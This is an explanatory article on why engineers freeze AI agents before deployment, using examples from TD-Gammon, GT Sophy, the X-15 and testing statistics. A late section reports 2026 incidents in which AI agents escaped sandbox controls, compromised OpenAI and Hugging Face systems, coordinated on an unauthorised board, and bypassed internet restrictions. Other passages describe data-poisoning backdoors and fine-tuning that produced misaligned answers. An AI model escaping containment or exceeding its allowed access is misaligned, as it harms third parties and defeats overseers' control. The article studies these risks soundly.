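# Freezing an AI agent before deployment: reasons, analysis and costs

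## What does it mean to freeze an agent?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes an environment and chooses actions that affect it. Examples include a backgammon program, a warehouse robot, an autopilot and a language model that runs commands on someone's computer. Engineers usually let an agent's behaviour develop through adaptation rather than writing it out line by line. The agent practises in a simulator or plays against itself, or a population of variants competes and the better ones supply the next generation. Very often, engineers freeze the agent before deployment, which means they stop this process. A frozen agent still observes and acts, but experience no longer changes what it has learned. An agent that keeps changing in use is a learning agent. Some regulators make the same distinction with the terms "learned" and "learning" AI.

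An agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a function from the history of observations to a probability distribution over actions. Their system, OpenAI Five, plays the team video game Dota 2. Seven or eight times a second, its policy takes in roughly 16,000 numbers describing the game and assigns a probability to each of the thousands of actions available at that moment. The policy is a neural network, a very large formula whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters or weights, of which OpenAI Five has about 159 million. The policy stays the same unless these parameters change, in which case the same observations can lead to different actions.

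Adaptation is any lasting change that experience causes in an agent's policy. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) gives a clear example. TD-Gammon is a backgammon program with a network that estimates the likely outcome of a game from the position on the board. After each move in training, the program compares its new estimate with the previous one and changes each of the network's weights by the product of three quantities: a small constant called the learning rate, the difference between the two estimates, and a measure of how strongly that weight influenced recent estimates, with older ones usually counting for less. If the learning rate is zero, the product is also zero, so the weights stay the same however many more games the program plays.

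*Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) uses "deployment" to mean putting a trained policy into the environment it was meant for, where it makes decisions in the real world. Engineers usually deploy a snapshot, a saved copy of the parameters at one moment of training. In practice, freezing an agent means picking a snapshot and running it without further updates to its parameters.

### The learning rule

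A history *h* consists of every action the agent has taken so far and every observation it has received. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent by a learning rule σ, which takes a history and returns a policy. The policy takes the same history and returns probabilities for the next action. What the agent does after *h* is therefore σ(*h*)(*h*), where the first *h* selects the policy and the second is that policy's input. Behdin and colleagues let the rule return a probability distribution over policies, in which case freezing means that the rule assigns all the probability to one of them.

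Freezing removes only the first of these dependences. If engineers freeze the agent at history *h*, then for every continuation *h′*

σ(*hh′*) = σ(*h*),

where *hh′* is the old history with the new one added to its end. Whatever happens next, the rule returns the same policy. That policy still responds to its input, so a frozen robot brakes when a forklift truck crosses its path. It just does not become a more careful robot for having met one.

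To define agents that never stop learning, Abel and colleagues had to define stopping. They say an agent "sometimes reaches" a set of base policies if there is at least one possible history after which its action probabilities match those of a single member of the set forever. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) describes the same condition as the agent eventually adopting one fixed base behaviour permanently. This is weaker than what an engineer wants from freezing, because the agent needs to settle on only one history, whereas switching off the updates makes it settle on all of them. The definition also concerns only behaviour, so an agent whose update code is still running qualifies as long as the updates never change its action probabilities.

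An agent can also stop changing on its own. Behdin and colleagues train a network with 32 units and 64 parameters, using a step size (another name for the learning rate) that shrinks over time. Once the step size is set to zero, the agent's parameters no longer change. If a second procedure keeps adjusting the step size so that it never falls to zero, the agent never settles on one set of parameters. They also let one count an agent as having stopped if it stays very close to a single policy.

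Whether an agent counts as frozen depends on the set of base policies. Abel and colleagues prove that for any agent there are infinitely many sets from which it appears to be choosing, without itself belonging to the set. This can give odd results. If the base policies are "always heat" and "never heat", a thermostat set to 20 degrees switches between them for as long as the weather varies, so relative to that set it never stops learning, though nobody would say that it learns anything. If "heat below 20 degrees" is one of the base policies, the same thermostat has been frozen from the start. For an agent with a neural network, the useful set is the one the engineers searched during training, which is all the possible settings of the parameters. Relative to that set, "frozen" has its ordinary meaning.

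### What freezing leaves switched on

People often run freezing together with other changes that developers make before release.

Many agents take some random actions during training to find out what those actions lead to. Developers usually want less of this exploration in use, but turning it off does not stop the learning. TD-Gammon learned without deliberate exploration. It always made the move it rated best, even in its first games, when its weights were random, and the dice provided the variety. An agent can also be frozen with exploration left on, in which case it will keep doing some strange things at a constant rate.

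An agent's memory can keep changing after its parameters are fixed, which lets a frozen agent adjust to recent events. OpenAI Five contains a component called an LSTM, whose 4,096 units carry information from one moment of the game to the next. Five copies of the network each control one character. The copies have identical parameters but separate memory contents, and clearing those contents would leave the parameters unchanged.

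A frozen agent can still choose its actions partly at random. OpenAI Five samples its action from the probabilities that its network produces, so the same weights in the same situation can yield different moves. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes GT Sophy, an agent trained to race in the PlayStation game Gran Turismo. Its network outputs an average and a spread for steering and for speed, and the spread can range from almost none to almost uniform randomness. Freezing holds constant the probability of each action given what the agent has observed. This matters for testing because the agent's collision rate can then be stable even though no single trip is predictable.

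A frozen agent can consist of more than one network. For a race on the Sarthe circuit in October 2021, Wurman and colleagues gave GT Sophy a policy that was good at crowded starts and had it switch to a slightly more competitive one after 2,100 metres. They fixed both policies and the switching point beforehand, and nothing in the race could change them, so the pair counts as a single frozen agent.

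### Train-then-fix

Behdin and colleagues call the practice *train-then-fix* and find it throughout the history of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. TD-Gammon learned backgammon by playing against itself and was no longer learning when it competed. AlphaGo defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with a fixed policy. OpenAI Five was frozen when it beat Team OG, the Dota 2 world champions, in April 2019. GT Sophy also used fixed policies when it beat four of the world's best Gran Turismo drivers by 104 points to 52 in an October 2021 team race.

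Freezing an agent fixes the copy that plays, but the project may continue to develop new versions. The training run behind OpenAI Five lasted from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019, ending nine days after the match. It produced a new version of the parameters every 32 update steps, and Berner and colleagues kept old versions as opponents for a fifth of the practice games. Because versions differ, a result applies only to the version that played. Tesauro reports that, against leading humans, TD-Gammon 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games, version 2.0 lost 7 over 38, and version 2.1 lost 1 over 40. Learning doesn't explain all of that improvement, because version 2.0 also began to search further ahead. GT Sophy lost its first team race, in July 2021, by 86 to 70. The agent that won in October was a different one, with a larger network and a revised training regime.

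The habit of freezing agents comes partly from theory. Standard reinforcement learning theory assumes that the environment's rules don't change, and the goal is to find the best policy for that environment. Once the agent has found it, the agent has nothing left to learn. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling and Elelimy, 2025) lists this focus on optimal policies among four foundations it proposes to replace. Games also happened to suit freezing. Behdin and colleagues point out that in the celebrated cases, the environment was stationary or easy to simulate, or the deployment was too brief or too local for much to change. Where those conditions don't hold and a reward signal is still available, they argue, agents should never stop learning. GT Sophy's deployment is no longer brief, since the agent is now a permanent feature of a game with millions of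 players, according to Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026).

### A warehouse robot, from simulator to release

An agent might be a robot that carries bins from shelves to packing stations, on a floor it shares with people and forklifts. It observes laser range readings, its wheel speeds and its destination, and ten times a second it chooses a speed and a steering angle. The warehouse operator will accept it only if it collides on fewer than one trip in 1,000. In the engineers' test area, the robot can make 500 trips a day. A robot exactly at the limit would collide once every two days on average, so a day without a collision is only weak evidence that the robot meets the limit.

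The robot adapts in a simulator. Its engineers vary the layout, the traffic and how slippery the floor is. They reward deliveries, penalise collisions and save a snapshot at regular intervals, ending up with, say, 20 snapshots.

The last policy saved in training may well not be the best, even though it has had the most practice. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues, 2026) shows that policies improve, deteriorate and recover during a single training run. One cause is that the agent's behaviour produces its training data, so each change in the policy also changes the data for the next update. The paper finds that the usual ways of choosing, taking the final policy or the best of those evaluated periodically, can fall considerably short of the best policy of the run. It recommends a separate validation stage with a limit on how much computation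 it uses. Wurman and colleagues had the same trouble with GT Sophy. After its overall performance had levelled off, a later snapshot might be marginally better at overtaking in another car's slipstream and marginally worse at a chicane. They filtered the saved policies on lap times and collisions, tested the rest on a set of prescribed driving tasks, and had a committee study the rankings and videos. The short-listed policies then raced one another, and the finalists raced human test drivers, whose opinions counted towards the decision.

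Trials on that scale take time, and robots are slower to test than racing games. *RACE* (2026) proposes ranking a robot's snapshots without running them, by scoring each snapshot's predictions on recordings of successful runs. These scores are a substitute for success rate in use, which is still the measure that matters.

The highest score among several snapshots also tends to overstate how good that snapshot is. *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of household tasks for humanoid robots, notes this problem in choosing the best of about 20 snapshots, each tested in 100 trials. Depending on the training method, the best snapshot scored between 5.5 and 13.6 percentage points above the average of the last five. Some of that gap may be real skill, but some of it is luck. Suppose that all 20 snapshots for the warehouse robot collide on two trips in 1,000, twice the limit, and that each makes 500 test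 trips. Each has a chance of 0.998 to the power 500, or about 37 percent, of finishing without a collision. Around seven of the 20 would do so, and an engineer who picked one of them and quoted its test record to the operator would badly understate its collision rate.

The remedy is to choose a snapshot using one set of trials and evaluate it on another. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026) does this for language-model agents that work at a computer's command line. It selects a snapshot by performance on validation tasks, then runs only that one on the benchmark that supplies the published score. The robot's engineers rank their 20 snapshots in simulation, on warehouse layouts not used in training, and take only the best, snapshot 14, to the test area. Its parameters are the same on Thursday as they were on Monday, so if the conditions are comparable, the engineers can combine the two days' trips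 as evidence about one policy.

If snapshot 14 passes, the engineers copy its parameters to every robot in the fleet. They keep parameter updates off and also turn off exploration, so each robot takes the action its policy rates most probable. Each robot starts every trip with an empty memory, as it did during testing. The robots record their trips, and the recordings may later help train a successor, but that successor will be a new candidate that has not made any test trips.

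## Why not let the agent keep learning while it is in use?

A warehouse robot that kept learning could adjust to a newly painted floor or a busier loading bay without an update from its engineers. Some agents learn successfully in use, but engineers usually freeze agents before deployment, partly because of problems with systems that kept adapting.

### Learning from mistakes requires mistakes

An agent that learns by trial and error has to try actions whose results it can't yet predict, and some of them turn out badly. In a common form of exploration, the agent ignores its policy with a small fixed probability and picks an action at random. Suppose that the warehouse robot does this with probability 0.05 at each decision. It makes ten decisions a second, so on a three-minute trip it makes 1,800 decisions, of which about 90 are random. A random action lasts only a tenth of a second and usually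 happens on open floor, so suppose that just one in 10,000 causes a collision. The expected number of collisions from exploration is then

1,800 × 0.05 × 0.0001 = 0.009 per trip,

or nine in every 1,000 trips. The operator's limit is fewer than one. At 500 trips a day, exploration alone would cause four or five collisions a day, even if the policy itself never hit anything.

The figure of one in 10,000 is a guess, and the real figure could be much lower. The robot could also explore less. With a probability of 0.005, exploration would cause 0.9 collisions per 1,000 trips, which is just inside the limit but leaves almost no room for the policy's own collisions. The robot would also try only a tenth as many random actions, so it would probably learn more slowly. Engineers could forbid random actions when something is close by, but then the robot would never try alternatives in close encounters,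 where a better policy would help most.

Even a robot that learned without deliberate exploration, as TD-Gammon did, would learn about collisions mainly by colliding with things. In a simulator, those collisions use only computing time.

### Adaptation can make a system unstable

Adaptation can also cause trouble without random actions. The best-known case is the X-15, a rocket plane that flew from 1959 to 1968. A B-52 bomber released it at about 45,000 feet. It could then climb above 350,000 feet, where there is almost no air for the control surfaces to push against, and return to dense air a few minutes later.

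The X-15 had an automatic system that damped unwanted rotation by moving the control surfaces to oppose it. The system's gain was the amount of surface movement it ordered for each degree per second of rotation. A simplified model shows why the gain matters. Suppose that the system makes one correction at a time, with a gain of *K*, and that each degree of surface movement changes the rotation by an amount *E*. After one correction, a rotation *r* becomes

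(1 − *KE*)*r*.

A gain that works well in thin air can be dangerous in denser air. If *KE* is 0.5, each correction halves the rotation. If the aircraft then descends into denser air and *E* becomes five times as large, *KE* rises to 2.5, and a correction changes the rotation from *r* to −1.5*r*. The aircraft now rotates in the opposite direction, 1.5 times as fast, and the next correction makes it rotate even faster.

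On two of the three X-15s, the pilot selected the gain. The third had an adaptive controller that changed its own gain in flight. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the controller raised the gain until the control system began to oscillate, at the verge of instability, and then adjusted it to keep the oscillation small. This made the aircraft respond to the pilot in nearly the same way across almost all flight conditions, and its designers didn't need accurate aerodynamic data in advance. The adaptive aircraft was better than the other two outside the atmosphere and during re-entry. In the other phases of flight, pilots rated the two kinds of system about equally.

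The method relied on detecting a small, fast oscillation. A large or rapid command from the pilot could overload the electronics and hide the oscillation, and the controller then raised the gain past the safe limit. The control surfaces couldn't move fast enough to keep up with their commands, and the delay made the aircraft less stable. The same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so a problem in pitch could use up all the control available for roll. NASA reports two flights on which the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll for this reason. Electrical noise and turbulence could instead lower the gain when the pilot needed it.

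On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew the adaptive X-15 on its 65th flight. Barshi, Statler and Orr give a timeline of the flight in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, the motor of a wingtip experiment began arcing, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Adams reported warning lights and the loss of his pitch and roll dampers, while ground control kept telling him that the flight looked good. The aircraft drifted off its heading, and about four minutes after launch he reported that he was in a spin. After three turns, the aircraft came out of the spin into an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the adaptive controller began driving the control surfaces back and forth to their limits at their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that, and Adams died.

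Barshi and colleagues conclude that the electrical disturbance started the accident and that the controller's oscillations produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft. They also think ground control could very likely have saved the flight by aborting it when the malfunctions appeared. Adams was supposed to disengage the adaptive controller when he switched to manual control, which would probably have prevented the oscillations. Adaptation was therefore not solely to blame, but the aircraft had already come out of its spin when the controller made it impossible to fly. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (2014), Dennehy, Orr and colleagues call the crash the only aerospace flight accident to kill crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

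A badly chosen constant gain can also make the system unstable, but engineers can calculate beforehand how close the system is to instability at each speed and altitude. When the gain changes in flight, that margin also depends on what happened earlier in the flight. NASA's engineers connected the adaptive controller to a full-size working mock-up of the X-15's controls and fixed several problems before the first flight. They recognised the danger of large commands early in development, but it remained when the aircraft flew.

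Some thirty years later, NASA introduced neural networks into flight control more gradually. NASA's *Intelligent Flight Control System* (2002) describes a project that used a modified F-15 to help pilots land aircraft with failed or damaged control surfaces. For 15 flights in spring 1999, the F-15 carried a network trained on wind-tunnel data, with parameters that stayed fixed in flight. The team later added networks that learned during flight. Phelan, writing for FlightGlobal, describes a flight evaluation of one of these later networks.

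*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, by Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, describes tests of a learning network that directly adjusted an F-15's controls. Eighty times a second, the learning rule compared the aircraft's response with the desired one and, if the difference was large enough, changed the network's weights to reduce it. To imitate a failure, the software held one of the aircraft's two movable tail surfaces still. Two pilots then flew in formation, with learning off and with it on, and rated the handling from 1 (best) to 10.

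With learning on, the aircraft generally responded better in pitch, and in one case the network reduced unwanted rolling by about 30 percent. But one pilot's corrections set off a rolling oscillation in two of his three tests with learning on. He rated fine sideways control at 7 in both, worse than the 4 and 3 he had given fine tracking with the same failures and learning off.

To find the cause, the engineers recorded the weights at the end of each test and held them constant in a mathematical model of the aircraft. In effect, they had to freeze the network to understand what it had learned. By changing individual weights, they traced the problem to one that fed the aircraft's roll into its pitch control. Strengthening another weight would have fixed it, but the learning rule never did so. The engineers had set the rule to ignore small errors so that the network wouldn't constantly react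 to them, and the roll errors stayed below the threshold even during the oscillation. A lower threshold would let the network respond, but might make it too sensitive.

These were early results, and the pilots were learning as well. One pilot rated fine tracking at 5 on his first attempt with a failed surface and at 3 on a later date, with the network's learning off both times. *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, reports a follow-up with an improved version and describes the earlier flights as promising for damage that destabilised the aircraft, but showing little or no improvement for failed control surfaces.

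### Other people can steer what the agent learns

An agent that learns from the people it meets gives them some control over its policy, which they may use without meaning to. If workers in one aisle often cut in front of the warehouse robot, a learning robot may learn to avoid that aisle because its deliveries there are slow. People can also influence the policy deliberately by giving the agent misleading experience so that it learns what they want, which is called data poisoning.

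The usual example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Microsoft withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist and antisemitic messages. Peter Lee, who ran Microsoft's research division, apologised in a blog post, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that the company had tested Tay under a variety of conditions but had overlooked a vulnerability, which a coordinated attack exploited. Some of the worst messages appeared because users asked Tay to repeat their words, which a frozen chatbot could also do. Tay is therefore good evidence that people will try to corrupt a public chatbot, but it is less clear how much of the damage came from learning.

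Freezing stops users from changing an agent's parameters after release, although they may still influence it through its memory. It also gives engineers time to check the training data. But it preserves anything harmful the agent has already learned. Souly and colleagues, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), planted a hidden trigger in language models by adding 250 documents to their training data. This number was enough for models with 600 million parameters and for models with 13 billion, although the larger ones had trained on more than 20 times as much data. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish. If a developer froze and released such a model, every copy would contain the trigger.

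### New learning can damage old learning

Learning can also do harm when nobody is trying to corrupt the agent. A neural network uses the same parameters for many skills, so a change that improves one can spoil another. Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when training on a new task destroys a network's ability to do an old one. McCloskey and Cohen reported in 1989 that a network trained to add one to single-digit numbers lost that ability when they then trained it to add two.

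A very small network is enough to show how this happens. Suppose that the warehouse robot's braking force is

*b* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂,

where *x*₁ is 1 if there is something ahead and *x*₂ is 1 if that thing is moving. After training, both weights are 1. A forklift truck crossing the robot's path makes both inputs 1, so the braking force is 2, which is the right amount. The warehouse then hangs plastic strip curtains in its doorways, and the robot should drive through them without braking. A curtain is ahead but isn't moving, so the braking force is just *w*₁, and the robot learns to reduce that weight to 0. When the next forklift crosses its path, the robot brakes with a force of 1, half of what it needs.

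The robot had no warning because nothing went wrong with a forklift while it was learning about curtains. Weights of 0 and 2 would have handled both situations, but practice on curtains never changes *w*₂ because the input to that weight is always 0.

One defence is to keep a set of old test cases and retest the agent on them as it learns. Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023), in *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, include such a set in a design for a vision system on US Navy ships. They point out that a system that keeps learning may also learn from data it has labelled wrongly. New images arrive without correct labels, so the system can't measure its accuracy on them and has to rely on indirect signs, such as its confidence. In their tests on rotated pictures of digits, retraining kept accuracy higher when the pictures changed slowly but made no significant difference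 when they changed quickly.

Further training can weaken a language model's refusals of dangerous requests. Developers train models to refuse, and customers may then fine-tune them, which means training them a little more on their own examples. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi et al., 2023) found that ten harmful examples, costing less than 20 cents to train on, were enough to undo the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training on ordinary data with no harmful content also weakened the model's refusals, though by less.

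Later experiments showed that the damage could spread well beyond the subject of the new training. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a newer OpenAI model, GPT-4o, on 6,000 examples in which the assistant provided insecure code without mentioning the security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about 20 percent of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, for example saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

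Both teams chose their training data in advance and tested the model afterwards. An agent that learned from its users would keep making the same kind of changes, often without anyone testing the result. The experiments don't show how quickly normal use would weaken its refusals, but the result with ordinary data suggests that they could weaken without an attack.

### One policy is easier to test and answer for

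Suppose the warehouse operator has 200 robots. If they are frozen, they all run snapshot 14, so a test of one is evidence about the rest in comparable conditions. If each robot keeps learning separately, there could be 200 different policies by the end of the first day. Giving each robot one day in the test area would take 200 days, and the robots still at work would keep changing during that time. The robots could pool their experience and share one set of parameters, but the tests would still be out of date whenever those parameters changed.

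The F-15 flights show how quickly copies can diverge. In six formation tests, the network used the same learning rule and faced failures that the engineers expected to have almost the same effect on handling. Its weights still settled at different values from test to test, typically after about a minute, and in two of the six tests the aircraft responded abnormally in roll. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* raises the same problem and says that it isn't possible to qualify each version of a system that learns in use.

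Freezing an agent also makes it easier to say who is responsible for what it does. If a frozen robot hits a forklift, investigators can ask whether the engineers released a bad policy or the operator used it in unsuitable conditions. If the robot has been learning for six months, the operator's traffic has partly shaped its policy, and the engineers can say that the robot they delivered would have braked. Microsoft's response to Tay was similarly ambiguous. The company took responsibility for failing to foresee the attack but also blamed the users who carried it out.

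Identical copies also have identical faults. If snapshot 14 can't detect a pallet wrapped in clear plastic, none of the 200 robots can. That makes a missed fault more serious, although the engineers can correct the whole fleet by replacing one policy.

### Is the adaptation phase safe?

The case for freezing assumes that the agent can make its mistakes somewhere harmless before release. That assumption is easy to defend for the warehouse robot, since a simulated forklift can't injure anyone. But language-model agents often practise on real computers that may be separated from the rest of the internet only by software barriers, and those barriers failed more than once in 2026.

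In July, OpenAI was evaluating the cybersecurity skills of several of its models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and their actions went against the goals of the tasks OpenAI had given them. Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an attack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before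 Hugging Face breach* (2026), drawing on OpenAI's technical account, reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs.

In another incident, on 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got round restrictions on its internet access and reached a chatbot outside the company. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

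These incidents most weaken the argument about trial and error, because mistakes during adaptation are harmless only if their effects stay inside the practice environment. If an agent is good at using computers, its developers need evidence that the effects will stay there. A frozen agent can also still do harm with skills it already has. The Hugging Face attack took place during an evaluation, when developers normally run a fixed snapshot.

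Learning in deployment could still be worse than learning in a separate adaptation phase. A deployed agent may have access to real systems as part of its job, so it can cause damage without escaping from anything. A separate phase puts a barrier between the agent and those systems, and developers can stop a training run without shutting down a service that people depend on. How much protection this gives depends on how strong the barrier is and whether anyone acts on the warnings.

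Even if the adaptation phase is dangerous, fixing the parameters at release still stops users from retraining the agent, protects its existing skills from new learning and keeps its copies identical. But developers need to treat adaptation as a separate hazard and limit what an agent could reach if its containment failed. The F-15 engineers had to take similar precautions because their network was learning with a pilot on board. They capped its weights and put limits and safety monitors on a separate processor from the learning software.

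## How much can repeated testing show about a frozen agent?

The warehouse robot's engineers must show the operator that snapshot 14 meets the limit of one collision in 1,000 trips. Because every trip uses the same frozen policy, they can pool trips from different days and robots to estimate one probability, *p*, that snapshot 14 collides on a trip. If a robot learned after every trip, *p* could change each time, and the engineers would have only one trip as evidence about each value.

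### A run without collisions

If the probability of a collision is *p*, the probability of finishing one trip without a collision is 1 − *p*, and the probability of finishing *n* trips without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A robot with a high collision rate is unlikely to complete a long clean run. The engineers can therefore look for the rate at which their clean run would have had only a 5 percent chance of happening:

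(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.001, *n* is just over 2,994. If the robot makes 2,995 trips without a collision, the engineers can claim a rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95 percent confidence. At 500 trips a day, the trips take six days.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln 0.05 is close to −3. The upper limit on the collision rate after *n* clean trips is therefore about 3/*n*, an approximation known as the rule of three. After one clean day of 500 trips, the limit is about 6 in 1,000, six times what the operator will accept.

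The 95 percent describes the test, not this robot. If the engineers tested many robots that were at or above the limit, no more than 5 percent would pass. To calculate the probability that snapshot 14 is below the limit, they have to start with some belief about *p* and update it using the results, as Bayesian statisticians do. If they start by treating every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely, they need 2,994 clean trips for a 95 percent probability, one fewer than before. But hardly anyone believes that a robot fresh from successful simulations is as likely to collide on 90 percent of its trips as on 1 percent. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue for starting with what one actually knows rather than with a belief chosen to be conservative.

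A clean record also gives less reassurance about the future than it may seem to. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider an observer with no prior knowledge of a system that has run for a time *t*₀ without failing. For this observer, the probability that it runs for a further time *t* without failing is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

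When *t* equals *t*₀, this is one half, so after 2,995 trips without a collision, such an observer should expect an even chance of a collision in the next 2,995. If the operator's 200 robots each make 100 trips a day, the fleet will complete those trips within a few hours. This doesn't contradict the test result, since a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 20 collisions a day across the fleet, but the operator may want a stricter limit.

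The test also rejects many good robots. One that collides once in 2,000 trips, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 2,995 trips without a collision. Even one that collides once in 10,000 trips fails about a quarter of the time. If the engineers decide beforehand to allow one collision, they need about 4,740 trips. They can't safely decide this afterwards. If they plan for 2,995 trips and extend the test to 4,740 only when they see a collision, the probability that a robot exactly at the limit passes rises from 5 to 7.6 percent.

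### What the calculation assumes

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the trips are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances for the next. The test trips must also be representative of the trips the agent will make in use. If the test area has fewer forklifts than the warehouse, a clean run there is weak evidence of how the agent will perform in the warehouse. In an email that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Lorenzo Strigini describes the corresponding assumption for cars as "invariance in a system and the way it is used". Freezing keeps the learned part of the system the same, but the engineers have to keep the other parts and the conditions of use the same.

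Clearing the robot's memory before each trip helps with independence, but trips on the same day still share the same floor. Suppose that snapshot 14 never collides on a dry floor and collides on 4 percent of trips on a wet one, and that the floor is wet on one day in 20. Its overall rate is

0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002,

or twice the limit. If the floor condition varied independently from trip to trip, the robot would have about a 0.25 percent chance of passing the test. But if the floor stays wet or dry all day, the robot will pass whenever all six test days are dry, and the probability of that is 0.95⁶, or about 74 percent. The engineers would have 2,995 trips but only six samples of the weather.

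They could spread the trips over more days, or wet the floor deliberately and test the two conditions separately. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives a statistical method for calculating how much confidence failure-free tests support when they may be correlated. One of its examples treats each mile driven by a self-driving fleet as a separate trial. The paper acknowledges that this is a coarse model, because driving is continuous.

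### Rarer failures need much longer tests

The rule of three makes dangerous machines hard to test, because a failure-rate limit ten times stricter requires a test ten times longer. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applies the zero-failure calculation to self-driving cars. In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. To show at 95 percent confidence that its death rate was no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

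That is the easiest case, since it assumes that nobody dies. Once there are some deaths, analysts have to estimate a rate from them, and Kalra and Paddock find that this takes billions of miles of driving. Injuries and crashes happen more often, so measuring their rates takes far less driving.

| What the test should show, at 95 percent confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million miles) |
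|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| The rate is 20 percent below that of human drivers, with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

Smaller improvements take more testing to detect. If self-driving cars reduced deaths by 5 percent rather than 20 percent, detecting the improvement would take 215 billion miles of driving instead of 11 billion.

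Companies have since driven enough to answer some of these questions. Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless taxis between 2021 and 2024. It found 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 200, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Part of the difference comes from where the taxis drove, which was only on city streets and mostly on slower ones. The same mileage shows very little about deaths. At the average US rate, human drivers would have caused about half a death in 50 million miles, so a fleet no safer than they are would probably have had none either.

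By September 2026, Waymo was reporting 271 million miles and 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). The mileage is almost exactly what the zero-failure calculation requires, but the record fails that test because it includes a death. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo vehicle, fell into the road and died when another car hit him. It is hard to blame the taxi, but the national death rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so the comparison has to include this one. Even if it is the only death counted, a fleet as dangerous as the average driver would have a record at least this good about 21 percent of the time.

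Companies also typically update self-driving vehicles while road testing continues, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. A fleet's total mileage is therefore evidence about a series of agents, and only the miles since the last update come from the agent now on the road.

Aircraft have even stricter requirements. Littlewood and Strigini give the usual figure for airliner systems as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. This limit is reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies about 100 million hours in 30 years, which at that rate still gives about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure. To demonstrate the rate at 95 percent confidence, a system would have to run for three billion hours without failing, about 30 times the fleet's total flying time over those 30 years. Littlewood and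 Strigini reported that certification guidelines for airliner software set no numerical error rate, because no available method could confirm one.

Strong evidence from other sources can shorten the test, but then most of the confidence comes from that evidence. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer wants to be 50% confident that a program will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand. The observer essentially has to have that confidence before the test begins.

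Another option is to require less reliability from any single system. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that never credited safety-critical software with a failure rate better than 1 in 10,000 demands, which about 30,000 trials without a failure can support. Designers then add separate safety mechanisms. If the warehouse robot fails to brake on one trip in 1,000 and a backup fails one time in 1,000, both fail on one trip in a million, provided that the two failures are independent. But a backup that also uses a laser would miss the same pallet wrapped in clear plastic. Experiments with software that separate teams had written for the same task also found that the versions failed together more often than independence would predict.

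### A changed agent needs new trips

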